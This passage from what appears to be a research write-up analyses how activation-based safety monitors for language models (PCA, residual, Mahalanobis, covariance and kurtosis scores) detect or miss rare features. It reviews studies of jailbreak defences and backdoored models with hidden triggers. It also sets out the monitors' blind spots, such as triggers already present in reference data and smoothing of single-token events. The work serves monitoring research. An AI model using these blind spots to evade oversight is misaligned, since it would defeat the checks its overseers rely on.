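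A monitor can score an input by its position within the top principal components, by the part of it that lies outside them, or by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which uses every direction and divides by the variance in each. It can also compare the covariance matrix of a recent window of inputs with that of the reference data.

The table shows how far one active input moves each of these statistics, in units of the statistic's usual standard deviation. We assume d = 4,096 dimensions, a Gaussian background with equal variance in every direction, and a randomly oriented feature that is active on one reference input in 10,000.

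| Statistic | r = 10 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within the top 100 components | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Squared residual outside them | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Mahalanobis score | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Variance along w in a window of 10,000 inputs, w known | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Reading along w, w known | 10 | 20 |

### Scores within the top components

At p = 10⁻⁴ and r = 10, the feature adds only 1% to the variance along its direction w, so w is unlikely to be among the leading components. If w is perpendicular to all the components that the monitor keeps, projecting onto them removes the feature. The monitor's scores are then the same whether or not the feature is active, however large its magnitude.

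A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the top components. If the monitor keeps q of d components, they contain on average a fraction q/d of the feature's squared length, or 2.4% for 100 components out of 4,096. An input that activates the feature with r = 10 raises the squared distance within those components by 2.4, while the standard deviation of that squared distance is normally √200, or about 14. In a real layer, the leading components also have more background variance than the rest, which makes the feature even harder to detect.

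In *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, Tembine (2026) constructs an extreme case in which PCA keeps more than 99.9999% of the variance but loses all information about a rare class. The best possible classifier on the projected data then gives the same answer for every input. That answer is almost always right because the class is so rare, so neither accuracy nor retained variance reveals the loss.

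This proves that the failure can occur, but not that it is frequent in language models. The percentage is realistic, though. In the example layer, the feature with r = 10 and p = 10⁻⁴ accounts for 0.01/4,096 of the total variance, so a projection could delete the feature completely and still keep 99.9998% of the variance.

Monitors that keep a fixed share of the variance may retain very few directions. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the features of SAEs with 16,384 directions. To reach 90% of the variance, they needed 72 components for LLaMA3-8B, 43 for Qwen3-8B and 78 for GPT-oss-20B, less than 0.5% of the dimensions in each case.

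One of Chen and colleagues' detectors discards rare features based on how often they are active instead of their variance. It groups safe examples into clusters, keeps only the SAE features that are most often active on safe data (typically 1–2% of the dictionary), and measures an input's distance from the nearest cluster centre on those features. They tested it on harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks, using six models.

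AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unsafe input higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector's reported AUROC was between 0.762 and 0.937. Restoring the less frequent features lowered it by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and by 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models.

Discarding rare features did little harm on this benchmark, and on two models it helped considerably. The unsafe responses must therefore differ from the safe ones in features that are common in safe text. A good result on such a benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would catch an input that differs from safe text only in a rare feature.

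A small subspace can also work well when the designers know what to look for. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The defence projects hidden states onto a low-dimensional subspace and fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. Each generated token's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the benign centre minus its squared Mahalanobis distance from the malicious centre.

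TrajGuard stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 kinds of attack on four models, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. These figures include a second stage, in which a language model reads the text and decides whether to stop.

This evidence concerns known shifts, because the labelled malicious data determine what counts as risky. Any part of a feature outside the subspace affects neither distance. TrajGuard is also designed to ignore brief events. It removes the extreme scores from each group of eight tokens, averages the rest, smooths the result over time, and raises an alarm only after three consecutive steps above the threshold. A feature active on a single token would probably have no effect, even if its direction lay inside the subspace.

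### The residual outside the top components

The residual is the part of an activation vector that the top components cannot reconstruct. Since a rare feature has little influence on those components, most of the feature stays in the residual. With 100 components removed, a feature active at r = 10 adds about 98 to the squared length of the residual, compared with a normal spread of 89. At r = 20, it adds 390.

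A residual monitor can therefore detect the feature more easily because PCA doesn't represent it. The monitor instead misses features within the top components, and those features are mostly common or very strong.

The squared residual does not account for differences in variance among the remaining directions. Suppose 4,000 directions remain, half with variance 1 and half with variance 0.01. The squared residual then has a standard deviation of about 63, almost all of it from the noisier half. A feature with magnitude 1 in one of the quiet directions has r = 10, but it adds only 1 to the squared residual. It would raise the Mahalanobis score by about 100, or 1.1 of that score's standard deviations.

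The squared residual can also be more sensitive than the Mahalanobis score. A feature with magnitude 10 in one of the noisier directions also has r = 10, but it raises the squared residual by 1.6 standard deviations and the Mahalanobis score by only 1.1. The squared residual responds more strongly to features that are large in absolute terms, while the Mahalanobis score responds more strongly to those that are large relative to their own background.

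Chen and colleagues' second detector is a residual monitor that uses SAEs in place of principal components. For each cluster of safe examples, it learns which SAE features to keep and adjusts the SAE slightly to reconstruct that cluster. An input's score is the distance between its activation vector and the reconstruction. On the five larger models, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.893 for a Mahalanobis score on the activations.

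If an SAE has no direction for a rare feature, much of the feature should end up in this residual. SAEs tend to leave out rare features, which makes them less useful for interpreting the model but would help the monitor in this case. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it doesn't identify which features its unsafe inputs activate.

### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score combines all directions:

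S = (h − m)ᵀC⁻¹(h − m),

where m is the mean of the reference data. This is the squared length of the whitened activation vector, which is normally 4,096 ± 91 for a Gaussian background with d = 4,096.

On an even background, an active feature raises the score on average by

r²(1 − p)² / [1 + r²p(1 − p)].

The numerator is the squared shift, measured in background standard deviations, and the denominator accounts for the variance the feature added to the reference data. For r = 10 and p = 10⁻⁴, the increase is 100/1.01 ≈ 99, only slightly more than one standard deviation of the normal spread. For r = 20, it is 385, or 4.2 standard deviations.

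If the threshold is set so that one normal input in a thousand exceeds it, the monitor flags about 2% of active inputs when r = 10 and 84% when r = 20. A test along the feature's known direction would catch practically every active input even at r = 10, because the feature would shift the measurement by 10 standard deviations.

This loss occurs because the score adds the random variation of 4,095 irrelevant directions to the signal from the one that matters. The covariance matrix contributes little to it, since dividing by 1.01 removes only 1% of the signal. The signal stands out by one standard deviation only when r² exceeds √(2d), which is also the condition for FOBI to need fewer inputs than PCA.

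The spread of 91 also depends on the background being Gaussian. If the squared lengths of whitened activation vectors vary by 10% from token to token, the spread is about 410, and even the feature with r = 20 raises the score by less than one standard deviation. A rise of four standard deviations would require r to be about 40.

If the feature already occurs in the reference data, making it stronger raises the score only up to a limit, because the score divides by a variance that includes the inputs where the feature is active. If a fraction p of the reference inputs lie at a distance D from the mean along w, the variance in that direction is at least pD², so the ratio of D² to the variance cannot exceed 1/p.

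This holds for any background covariance matrix, as long as the background is independent of the feature. If the feature's magnitude varies, the limit applies to the average over active inputs, and an unusually strong activation can exceed it.

| Activation rate in the reference data | Largest possible increase | In standard deviations, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 11 |
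| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 110 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

A feature active on 1% of reference inputs can raise the monitor's score by at most about one standard deviation, however strong it is. To raise it by more than four, a feature must be active on less than about 0.28% of them. The massive activations in Qwen3-8B occur on 0.8% of tokens, so they can raise the score by at most about 124, or 1.4 standard deviations.

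The limit is often desirable, since a monitor should not raise an alarm about something that is normal in its reference data. It becomes a problem if the reference data contain the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch. If a hidden trigger appears in 1% of the supposedly clean examples, the score will barely change when the trigger appears again.

Some monitors use only the variance of each coordinate, which is the diagonal of the covariance matrix, because estimating the full matrix takes more inputs than dimensions. The diagonal score gives extra weight to low-variance coordinates, but not to low-variance directions that combine several coordinates. In the earlier example with two variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, the second principal component has variance 1. A feature with magnitude a in that direction raises the full-covariance score by a² and the diagonal score by 0.4a².

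The diagonal score is also largely free of the 1/p limit. Suppose a feature with r = 100 is active on 1% of the reference inputs and its direction w is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. The feature increases the variance along w a hundredfold, so the full score rises by only 98 when the feature is active. It increases the variance of each coordinate by just 2.4%, so the diagonal score rises by about 9,570. Ignoring the correlations makes the diagonal score a less accurate measure of distance, but it also makes the score respond more to strong features that were already present in the reference data.

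### Mahalanobis scores on language models

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) applies the diagonal score to the difference between the last prompt token's activation vectors at each pair of neighbouring layers. It then combines the scores from all layers in a second Mahalanobis distance, calibrated on only 200 clean examples.

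The tests covered four models with 56 backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", which made the model insult the user or refuse to answer. Without a defence, nearly all triggered prompts produced the hidden behaviour.

With the monitor, backdoors got through on average 0.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 4.2% on Llama-3-8B and 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B. The averages for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each exclude one backdoor that got through about 77% of the time, in a model that also misbehaved on clean prompts. Including these backdoors raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The monitor also blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts, above its 10% target.

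Min and colleagues write that the most telling anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions, and suggest superposition as the reason. If so, a second-moment score could detect a feature that the top components miss. But they present this claim as motivation for their design, not as a measured result, and their ablation compares one layer with all layers rather than weighted with unweighted distances. Their low-variance dimensions are also individual coordinates, which need not match low-variance principal components.

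If one layer adds a rare feature and later layers leave it unchanged, the feature appears in only one of the differences between layers. It would appear at every later layer if the monitor used the activations themselves.

Chen and colleagues compared their detectors with a baseline, the Mahalanobis score, which uses the full covariance matrix. The reference set had about 206,000 safe examples for each model. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.756 on Qwen2-1.5B to 0.914 on Qwen3-8B. At a false positive rate of 5%, the score caught between 26% and 64% of unsafe inputs, while a linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%.

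The classifier had learned which direction to use, so its advantage resembles that of a test along the known direction over the Mahalanobis score. In the worked example with r = 10, the Mahalanobis score would have an AUROC of 0.78, while a test along w would be almost perfect.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" one. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with new names.

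The Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, with large differences between tasks. On Llama, the average AUROC across all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the arithmetic tasks but close to chance for sentiment and city populations, although the model had learned to behave differently on those tasks.

Detection depended on how far apart the two groups of activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured as the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 1%, and few did badly when it was above 10%. Both models have 4,096 dimensions, so if the background variance were spread evenly across them, these ratios would correspond to r = 6.4 and r = 20. The Gaussian model used here predicts an AUROC of about 0.62 at the lower value and above 0.99 at the upper one.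 These predictions are consistent with the results, although the variance of real activations is far from evenly spread.

Johnston and colleagues also tested for new features directly, by counting the active SAE features in each test input that had never been active in the reference data. On Llama, this count had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the Mahalanobis score, and the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Inputs with new features were apparently also the ones whose activation vectors were far from the reference data.

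In all three studies, the test inputs differ from the reference data as a group. Johnston and colleagues excluded Bob-like prompts from the reference data. Min and colleagues used 200 calibration examples, none containing triggers, and a harmless feature with p = 10⁻⁴ would have only a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

These results support the claim that a score based on second moments can flag a single input, at least for features that are absent from the reference data. None of the experiments varied how often a feature appeared in the reference data, so they do not test features that are rare there. The results also concern behaviour that moves the activations. When Min and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would answer wrongly, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58. In some models, the scores of wrong answers differed more between layers, but their average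 position had hardly moved.

### Comparing covariances between time windows

A monitor can also compare the covariance of the latest inputs with the reference covariance. One way is to whiten the new data with the reference covariance and look for directions in which the variance is well above 1.

A feature that activates at the same rate in both sets of data contributes equally to both, so the monitor has no difference to detect. A rare feature that has always been present will therefore not cause an alarm, except through chance fluctuations.

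A single active input has little effect on the covariance, because the window averages it with all the others. In a window of 10,000 inputs, one input at r = 10 adds 0.01 to the variance along w, which is less than the sampling error of 0.014. The same input would be obvious if the monitor measured each input along w directly. If the direction is unknown, the monitor has to search all 4,096 dimensions, and one input would stand out only if r were about 80 or more.

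A rise in the activation rate is easier to detect. By the PCA threshold from the earlier section on unknown directions, a new feature with r = 10 becomes visible in this window once it is active on about 64 of the 10,000 inputs. In a window of a million inputs, the required rate falls from 0.64% to 0.064%, but the required number of active inputs rises to 640. A monitor with a longer window can therefore detect rarer features, but only after more activations.

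This calculation assumes that nothing else changes. A different mix of texts in the new window could also raise the variance, as in the earlier comparison with a reference sample.

Johnston and colleagues tested a score that combines this comparison with a measure of how unusual each input is. They whitened the test data with the reference covariance and found the direction with the most excess variance. They then scored each input by interpolating between its Mahalanobis distance and its distance along that direction. The average AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama.

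The improvement shows how useful it is to know which direction to monitor, but it probably would not carry over to rare features. Johnston and colleagues note that they do not assume that anomalies are rare. If half of the test inputs are anomalous, they contribute 2,500 times as much variance as anomalies of the same size on one input in 10,000. At the lower rate, the direction with the most excess variance would usually be unrelated to the anomaly.

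### Adding the fourth moment

Since rare features affect the fourth moment more than the variance, a monitor could also track excess kurtosis, κ. The simplest version would compute κ in every window along a fixed set of directions from ICA or an SAE, and compare each value with the reference value for that direction.

Measuring kurtosis adds little for strong features. In a window of 10,000 inputs, one input at r = 10 raises κ along the feature's direction by 0.94, which is 19 standard errors for a Gaussian background. But the monitor already records that input's reading, which is 10 standard deviations from the mean. A threshold on readings identifies the input responsible without waiting for the window to end, which kurtosis can't do because it is computed over the whole window.

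Kurtosis is more useful for weaker features that recur. Suppose a monitor reads 16,384 directions and a feature has r = 4. A threshold of 4 standard deviations would produce about one false alarm for every two inputs, so single readings are of little use. If the feature becomes active on 1% of a window of 10,000 inputs, κ along its direction rises to about 1.8, or 36 standard errors. The variance rises by 16%, or 11 standard errors, which would also reveal the change if the background variance had stayed the same.

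Kurtosis cannot replace the variance in such a monitor, because κ rises and then falls as the activation rate increases, so two different rates can give the same κ. At r = 10, an increase in the activation rate from 0.1% to about 6% would leave κ at 8.2, while the variance along w would rise from 1.1 to 6.8 times the background variance.

The directions themselves are another limitation. A fixed dictionary may lack the feature that matters, especially if it is rare. Invariant coordinate selection (ICS) searches for directions in the data instead, by comparing two matrices that each describe how the data spread. One is the covariance matrix C. In a common version of the method, the other is

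C₄ = E[S(h − m)(h − m)ᵀ]/(d + 2),

where S is the input's Mahalanobis score. This is a covariance matrix in which inputs far from the mean count for more. For Gaussian data the two matrices are equal. ICS looks for the directions in which the variance according to C₄ differs most from the variance according to C.

An advantage over PCA is that rescaling a coordinate, or any other invertible linear change of coordinates, leaves these ratios unchanged. But after whitening, C₄ is the FOBI matrix divided by d + 2, so the method needs just as much data as FOBI. For one feature on a Gaussian background, the largest ratio is

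1 + κ/(d + 2).

At d = 4,096 and r = 10, this ratio is 1.002 for p = 10⁻³ and 1.0002 for p = 10⁻⁴. By the earlier estimate, detecting the difference from 1 takes about half a million inputs in the first case and 35 million in the second.

Once ICS has found a direction, a monitor can measure individual inputs along it, so a batch statistic can lead to a test for each one. The feature with r = 10 then stands out by up to 10 standard deviations instead of 1.1. But 35 million inputs at p = 10⁻⁴ include about 3,500 in which the feature is active, so the method can help only with a feature that keeps recurring and cannot catch its first occurrence.

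Tembine's remedy for PCA also reweights the covariance matrix, giving more weight to high-impact events. ICS gives more weight to any input far from the mean, so nobody has to specify which events matter. For the same reason, it will find harmless rare features as readily as dangerous ones.

Harmless rare features are common in language models, as Liu and Han's many detectors for ordinary words show. An alarm for high kurtosis would therefore go off constantly, so a monitor has to look for changes from each direction's usual kurtosis.

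Even this normal value of κ fluctuates between windows. A feature with r = 10 and p = 0.001 is active on about ten inputs in a window of 10,000, give or take three. This random variation moves κ by about 2 in either direction, more than 40 times the standard error for Gaussian data.

New features can be harmless. Suppose a layer has 5,000 harmless features that are each active on one input in a million. A reference set of a million inputs would lack about 1,840 of them, and each new window of 10,000 inputs would contain around 18 of the missing features for the first time. Any monitor sensitive enough to detect new rare features would have to handle these harmless ones too.

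False alarms can be a serious problem even for a detector that doesn't use fourth moments. When Chen and colleagues added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test data, the AUROC of their frequency-based detector fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so safe inputs typically scored higher than unsafe ones. They raised the AUROC to at least 0.962 on every model by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar safe data.
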